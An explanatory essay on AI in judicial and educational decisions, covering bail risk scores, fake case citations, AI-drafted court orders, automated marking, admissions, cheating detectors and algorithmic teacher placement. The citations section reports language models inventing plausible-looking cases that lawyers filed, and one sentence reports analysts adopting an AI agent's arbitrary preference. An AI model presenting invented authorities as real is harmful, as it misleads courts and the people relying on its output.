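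Accuracy is harder to measure, since nobody knows what a person held on cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation helps because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would misbehave. If the PSA improved the judge's choices, fewer of the 705 people released on a signature bond should have got into trouble when the judge had seen it. In Imai and colleagues' data, 202 of them went on to new criminal activity when the judge had seen the PSA, compared with 211 when the judge had not. For violent crime, the number was higher when the judge had seen it, at 44 compared with 36. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions on any outcome.

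They also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would have demanded cash bail unnecessarily from more people than the judge did. So would Llama 3, a 2024 language model they gave the same information. Current models are far more capable, but a better model can't do much with a dozen facts about someone's record, and the judge had heard more than that.

These results are interim and come from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) uses the Dane County trial to argue that an experiment's design can affect how judges respond to scores. For example, a judge who sees the PSA score in half of all cases might learn to guess it in the others. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a later trial of the same instrument in Utah, in which the researchers had all the information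 the judges had.

Other research likewise gives little sign that judges simply defer to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In Virginia, their influence on sentences declined over time. But judges don't always depart from a score for good reasons. In a study of 62 judges, those who did better than the algorithm used facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predicted misconduct. The Virginia judges also departed from the recommendations in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants. If judges have to state a reason for each departure, defendants can challenge weak reasons such as an out-of-state address.

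### Citations to cases that do not exist

Lawyers have been caught approving AI output without reading it far more often than judges have. A language model that lacks a suitable precedent may invent one with a plausible name, date and court. Under US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A lawyer who signs a filing that cites an invented case has certified it without that inquiry.

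In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a family sued over a fire they blamed on a hoverboard. Their lawyers cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had asked his firm's AI tool to add case law to a draft, and the two colleagues whose signatures also appeared on it had not read it. A federal judge in Wyoming fined the drafter $3,000 and each of the others $1,000.

England's best-known example is a homeless man's claim against a London council. According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), his lawyers cited five fictitious cases and then called them "minor citation errors". The judge referred the lawyers to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs. He could not establish that AI was to blame, but the lawyers had a duty to check the cases either way. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered this claim together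 with another in which a solicitor had relied on legal research his own client had done with AI. Of the 45 cases cited in that second claim, 18 did not exist.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions involving material invented by AI, including the first prominent one, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (December 2025) put the total at about 712, some 90 percent of them from 2025. By 10 October 2026, the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. The database includes cases where people represented themselves, and it counts only inventions that a court noticed, so it can't show what share of filings contain them.

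Judges and lawyers who use specialist legal tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. These systems may have improved since the study, and software can now check whether a cited case exists. Checking whether the case supports the argument is harder and usually requires reading it.

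### Why courts punish the lawyer

A court can't usefully punish an AI program, which has no licence to lose and has promised the court nothing, so responsibility falls on the lawyer, who has a licence and vouched for the filing by signing it. Having the lawyer check the citations also saves time overall. If looking up each of 20 citations takes three minutes, the lawyer can check them all in an hour. If the opposing lawyer and the judge can't rely on the lawyer's signature, each of them has to spend that hour too.

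A company that advertised its research tool as free of fabrications may share the blame, and a law firm might be able to sue it. But a court can protect itself from false filings without resolving that dispute. In the English case, the court didn't need to know whether a chatbot was involved.

It is harder to say whether punishment is fair to a junior lawyer who lacked time or training. In the English case, the High Court thought the very junior barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided against them, partly because of her inexperience and because of unanswered questions about who had trained and supervised her. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), the court told the leaders of barristers' chambers and law firms to adopt "practical and effective measures" so that everyone working there knows their duties when using AI.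 In future cases, it will ask whether they have done so.

Inexperience is a poor excuse for citing a case without opening it, because checking that a case exists takes little skill. It is a better excuse for misunderstanding a real case. Lack of time is a better excuse still if somebody else set the workload. Suppose a firm gives a trainee ten filings to finish in a day, with 20 citations in each. At three minutes per citation, checking them would take ten hours, before any writing. The trainee should refuse to sign, but the partner who assigned the work could foresee the result and had more power to prevent it. A court that fined only the trainee would make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. It could instead make the firm pay the costs and require the trainee to correct the filing and undergo training.

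### Orders that no judge had read

In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders that contained misquotations and referred to people who were not parties to the case. FedScoop reported that both judges said their staff had used AI to draft the orders, which went onto the court's public record before anyone had reviewed them. Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025).

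A faulty order can do more harm than a faulty filing because people have to obey it at once, and the losing side may have to appeal to remove it. Wingate's order temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. With a filing, an opponent and a judge have a chance to catch a lawyer's invented case before it affects anyone. Senator Charles Grassley, who questioned both judges, argued for this reason that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*).

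Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the two judges' different remedies. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders and introduced several levels of review. Printing the cases should catch invented ones, since they don't exist to be printed. Neither remedy ensures that the judge has decided the case. A draft may quote real cases accurately and still make one side's argument sound stronger than it is, and a judge who reads the draft first may never think of the argument it left out. Professional analysts mostly adopted the preference of Anthropic's AI agent in this way, even when that preference was random.

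A judge could guard against this by writing down the result and the two or three main reasons for it before asking a person or an AI for a draft. The judge could then check the draft against those notes. Writing them would take a few minutes in a simple case, and judges ought to be doing it already in difficult ones.

### Small disputes and a right of appeal

For small disputes, some people would go further and let AI decide, with a right of appeal to a human judge. Suppose a tenant wants £400 of a deposit back. A lawyer would cost more than that, and a hearing may be months away, so the tenant may well give up. A free ruling within a day is much better than no decision. Software may also treat similar cases more consistently than a series of tired judges would.

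In a hypothetical court, an AI system decides 10,000 small claims and human judges hear only the appeals. The AI system gets 500 claims wrong, compared with the 800 that judges would get wrong if they decided them all. If one in five of the people it wrongs appeals, along with one in 20 of those who rightly lost, judges hear 575 appeals instead of 10,000 claims. If they correct 90 of the 100 wrong rulings appealed and wrongly reverse 10 correct ones, 420 errors remain. The judges could also spend about 17 times as long on each case.

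However, most of the remaining errors fall on people who didn't appeal, perhaps because they were ill, spoke little English or assumed that the computer must be right. A landlord with 300 properties will appeal whenever it pays to, and can learn over many claims which wording gets better results from the system, while an individual tenant uses it only once.

The 5 percent is also hard to establish. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court, but that the legal correctness of an opinion is inherently difficult to measure. A court could have several judges decide the same sample of claims without seeing the AI's rulings, but where the judges disagreed, the court would have no agreed answer to compare with the AI's.

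Small claims are not always routine. A tenant's claim for a £400 deposit may depend on whether the landlord is lying about a stain on the carpet, or on a point of law that affects thousands of other tenants. If such cases never reach a judge, the law on deposits stops developing. People who think certain decisions must be made by a human will object less to a machine ruling on £400 than on a prison sentence, but a tenant who loses £400 may be unable to buy food the next month.

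An appeal against an AI's ruling protects people only if the judge decides the case afresh. A judge who asks whether the ruling was reasonable will uphold many rulings they would not have made themselves. The appeal should also be free and easy to start, and the AI's ruling should state reasons the tenant can dispute, such as "the photographs show that the stain was new".

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, has a more cautious scheme. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The AI assesses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before it takes effect. Reviewing every case saves less time than reviewing only those that are appealed, and it works only if the arbitrator checks the draft rather than just signing it. Public courts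 have moved more slowly. In 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied a widely repeated story that it was building a "robot judge" for small claims, and Italy's Law 132 rules out such a system by reserving these decisions for judges.

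## Teachers, schools and AI in education

A teacher who marks 200 exam scripts makes 200 decisions, and any of the students may ask for the reasons. Schools and universities also decide whom to admit and whom to punish for cheating, and in some countries an education ministry decides where each teacher works. AI now plays a part in all these decisions, and the EU's AI Act classes marking and admission as high-risk uses. A teacher often has an advantage over a judge at a bail hearing because the teacher has known the student for months or years. Whether that knowledge helps the student depends on when the teacher can use it.

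### Marking

AI marking appeals mainly because it saves time. *Edhivo* (2026), written by the developers of a marking platform, estimates that a teacher needs 1,000 minutes to mark open-ended answers from 200 students by hand (five minutes per student) and 500 minutes to check marks that the platform proposes (two and a half minutes per student). A teacher who read every answer as closely as before would lose much of the saving.

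Some AI marks are very close to teachers' marks. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), two instructors and an AI system separately marked the same five homework submissions. Agreement between the instructors was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the AI's agreement was 0.87 with one instructor and 0.84 with the other. Five submissions is a very small sample, but *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, which reports randomised trials, also found tiny average differences between AI and human grades.

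In other comparisons, models agreed poorly with human markers. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven current models with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. The average gap ranged from 13.9 to 48.1 points out of 100, and every model gave lower marks on average. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the projects most like the assistants did, but its marks averaged 41 points lower. A university could correct uniform strictness by raising every mark, but only if it had enough human marks to measure the difference. A uniform correction wouldn't fix the errors in a study of psychology essays cited in *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), where the machine was too lenient with weak work and too harsh with strong work. As that paper's full title says, agreement is specific to the model, the prompt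 and the institution, so a school can learn little from a vendor's agreement figure.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that the AI's marks for handwritten exams averaged 0.68 above the human marks, a small difference but enough to turn some narrow fails into passes. The paper recommends that a person review every grade before it enters the official record.

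Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested such a review with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list showing which were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, worth 8, and others saw one, worth 2, so the proposed mark was always three points too low or too high. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the rest that an AI had.

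When the proposed mark was too low and was attributed to a colleague, teachers' own marks were still 1.4 points from the fair one on average. When it was attributed to AI, the remaining error was 22 percent larger, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference, and the remaining error was nearly two points either way. The experiment had no group without a proposed mark, so it can't show exactly how much the proposed mark of 5 influenced teachers. But teachers could work out the right mark from the list in front of them, and much of the error remained. They deferred more to AI only when the proposed mark was too low, and the models also marked the data science projects too low.

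Teachers can also make mistakes by overruling the AI. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking each question required. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4 percent of the time.

Most of what the teacher knows and the system doesn't is about the class. The Greek teachers mentioned students who had been ill, lessons missed because a teacher was absent, and learning difficulties. One asked how to grade a girl who would be "married off at 12" if the school held her back. Only some of these facts should affect the mark. If nobody taught the topic of question 4, the teacher has a good reason to drop the question for everyone. The family's plans for the girl have no bearing on how well she knows algebra, but they matter a great deal to whether she should repeat the year, so the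 teacher can give her an honest mark and still argue for moving her up.

Teachers also know the conventions of their own course, such as which steps of a proof a student may skip by week six. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that teaching assistants relied on this kind of judgement, while the model sorted answers into fixed categories. The paper suggests that the model point out possible problems and the assistant decide the mark. A comment such as "line 4 assumes what it should prove" is quicker to check than a finished mark.

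A teacher who is responsible for a mark must be able to show the student where they lost points and be willing to change the mark. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a school pilot in which teachers found that students examined the AI's assessments closely and expected the teacher to confirm, revise or explain them. In a study reported by the University of Cambridge, many students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. More accurate software might not change their minds, because part of their complaint is that nobody would have read what they wrote.

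### Admission

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores were more than four points apart. According to Fortune (2025), an AI model trained on past essays and the scoring rubric has now replaced one of the two readers. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) explain that a second person reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points, and that staff make all final decisions.

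The university describes the AI as confirming the human reader's score for an essay, whereas usually a person checks the software. If the two score independently, this is a good way to catch a tired reader's slip, but it can't catch a mistake that both make. Suppose an applicant writes awkwardly about looking after a brother with epilepsy. The reader gives the essay 5, and so does the model, which learned from earlier readers' scores. Nobody looks again, although another reader might have given it 9. Two human readers can also share a prejudice, but a model trained on past scores is likely to share the most common one.

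An admissions officer may know that an applicant's school offers no advanced courses, or may connect her essay with a drop in her grades in the year her brother fell ill. To answer for a rejection, the officer would have to explain it from the whole file. If low AI essay scores mean that nobody reads the rest of the file closely, staff can't do this, even if they make every final decision. The risk grows with the pressure on staff time, which Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) gives as a reason colleges are adopting these tools.

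### Accusations of cheating

Detection software estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote. Even a fairly accurate detector gives weak evidence against any one student, because most of the essays it examines are honest. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and the detector flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. It would flag 80 AI-written essays and 45 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
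|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The student wrote it | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All essays | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 flagged students, 45 (36 percent) are innocent. The detector's two rates are assumptions, but the share of AI-written essays is roughly realistic for Australia. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, classed 10 percent of recent submissions there as more than 80 percent AI-written. That figure also comes from a detector, so it contains the same kinds of error. If AI had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector would flag 16 guilty students and 49 innocent ones.

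False alarms also add up over a degree. A student who honestly writes 20 essays has a 64 percent chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, and a student whose style resembles a machine's will be flagged repeatedly.

Among flagged essays the odds of guilt are 80 to 45, but a teacher can improve on these odds by looking for other evidence. If the teacher finds a reference to a book that doesn't exist, and such references are ten times as common in AI-written essays, the odds become 800 to 45, or about 95 percent. If the student instead explains the argument fluently in conversation, and honest students are ten times as likely to do this, the chance of guilt falls to about 15 percent. A teacher who has seen the student's drafts or classwork may know enough to decide without the detector.

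Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, citing internal documents, that Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. One student nurse waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes she missed out on one because of it. An AI detector rated a student paramedic's essay 84 percent AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him another copy of the essay without the detector's highlighting.

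ACU said it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone, but the emails and documents that Bergin describes indicate that staff regularly relied only on the detector's report. Both could be true if staff accused students based on the report and investigators later dropped the cases. The students would still have had to prove their innocence in the meantime. Staff asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, and students said the people they met knew little about their degrees. Turnitin warns against using its reports as the sole basis for action against a student. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of its problems.

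A detection report can also influence the mark. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers mark the same paper, each with a fictitious detection report. Teachers who saw "7%" gave it 73.3 out of 100 on average. Those who saw "87%" gave it 60.6, and those who also saw four ordinary sentences highlighted in red gave it 51.6. Suspected cheating might justify less credit for originality, but teachers also gave lower ratings for logical structure, which doesn't depend on who wrote the paper. The contrast between 7% and 87% was deliberately extreme, and few of the teachers had used a detector before. Marking the paper before opening the report would let teachers judge its quality separately from whether the student cheated.

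A university can answer for an accusation only if it tells the student what the evidence is and considers the reply. Adelphi University in New York accused Orion Newby, a first-year student, after a detector reportedly gave his history essay a score of 100 percent. According to Newsday, the university thought the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, and Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring he received for them. Adelphi ran the tutoring programme itself, so it had access to information that the detector lacked. In January 2026 a court found the plagiarism ruling without merit because Adelphi had not considered Newby's evidence, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

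### Placing teachers in schools

In 2015 Italy began a large programme to hire teachers permanently, and the education ministry had an algorithm decide the placements. The law required the algorithm to go through each teacher's preferences in order, but some experienced upper-secondary teachers received posts in lower-secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and provinces far from home. In the next phase of hiring a few weeks later, posts that these experienced teachers had wanted went to teachers ranked below them. The experienced teachers complained that no official had looked at individual cases and that nobody could tell them how the algorithm worked.

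Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled for them in April 2019. Consiglio di Stato's *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019) encourages the use of software that leads directly to a final decision when there are many applications and fixed criteria. But it treats the algorithm as an administrative rule, which officials must be able to translate into ordinary legal terms and a judge must be able to review in full. The court found the procedure unlawful because nobody could explain the placements.

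In a second case, about teachers' transfers, Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) added the requirement that a human be able to "controllare, validare ovvero smentire" (check, confirm or reject) the automatic decision, and uses the English phrase "human in the loop" for this. The decision must also belong to the public body with the legal power to make it, and that body must be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful, even if the software company wants secrecy.

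Marchetti (2021), in *La garanzia dello human in the loop*, thinks the human-in-the-loop guarantee protects people better than the GDPR, whose exceptions are very wide. She doubts that officials can always live up to it, especially when an outside firm has built the software or the system learns from data. She mentions border guards who have about 12 seconds to decide whether to inspect a traveller whom a system has flagged. She also regrets that the court gave up people's right to be heard before an automated decision.

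An official could have checked much about the placements without reading any code. If a teacher ranked 40th asked for Bari and was sent to a school 600 kilometres away, while the teacher ranked 300th got Bari, the official could spot the discrepancy by comparing two lists and ask for an explanation. This check relies more on understanding what the rule was for than on private knowledge of the teacher. Correcting the result is harder, because giving the first teacher the post in Bari takes it from the second. An official who answers for the placement would therefore need to be able to find a vacancy or run the whole procedure again. The ministry corrected the first group's placements in August 2018, under an interim court order, nearly three years after the teachers had received them.

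### England's exam grades in 2020

Teachers in England supplied information for the 2020 grading algorithm but could not correct the grades it produced. When the pandemic closed schools, they predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm then fitted most of these rankings to a spread of grades based largely on each school's past results. If nobody at a school had recently earned an A in chemistry, the student ranked first would probably not get one either, even if her teacher knew that she was the best chemist the school had ever had.

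Ofqual overruled teachers because their predictions were generous overall, and if each teacher could have restored the original prediction, the grades would no longer have been comparable with other years'. That justifies adjusting grades across the country, but not leaving an exceptional student without anyone who could examine her work and change the result. After days of protest, the government dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' predictions, which led to the overall rise in grades that Ofqual had tried to prevent.

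The Italian court's test would have required someone able to reject an individual grade after seeing it. Teachers' rankings influenced the results, but teachers supplied them before there were any grades to evaluate.

### Learning to judge by doing the work

All these checks depend on people who can tell a good essay from a weak one. Today's teachers mostly learned this by writing essays and then marking hundreds of them by hand. If pupils let AI write their essays and trainee teachers let it do their marking, they may end up approving its work because they can't judge it. Similarly, someone who has never struggled through a proof may not notice that a step lacks a reason.

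Some evidence supports this worry. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes earlier research in which an automatic marker harmed students' learning when it marked wrong answers as correct, because the students were less likely to suspect a mistake. To spot the mistake, they needed the knowledge that the exercise was meant to teach. In radiology, misleading AI estimates hurt early-stage trainees much more than advanced ones. But beginners know less even if they have never used AI, so this result doesn't show that delegation held them back.

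More encouragingly, the same paper reports that students who practised proofs with an AI marker wrote proofs that scored 11 percent better than those of students without one. They wrote the practice proofs themselves, and the AI only assessed them. Whether students use AI may therefore matter less than whether they hand over the part of the work that teaches them to judge.

Experience of doing the work by hand does not guarantee good oversight either. The Greek teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, so most had learned to mark long before language models could do it, and they still left much of an obvious error uncorrected. Judging work may also be partly a separate skill from doing it, since a film critic can judge films without ever having directed one. A pupil who compares 30 AI drafts under a good teacher's guidance might learn more about essays than one who writes three.

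None of these studies followed people who delegated early until they became reviewers themselves. A university could test the claim on its trainee markers by having half of them mark by hand for a term while the others check AI marks. Both groups would then review the same 100 scripts, 20 of them with wrong marks, and the university would count how many errors each group caught and how many it introduced. Until someone does this, trainees could, as a precaution, mark the first 30 of 200 scripts before seeing the AI's marks. At the speeds that *Edhivo* estimates, the whole job would then take 575 minutes, compared with 500 for checking AI marks on every script and 1,000 for marking them all by hand.
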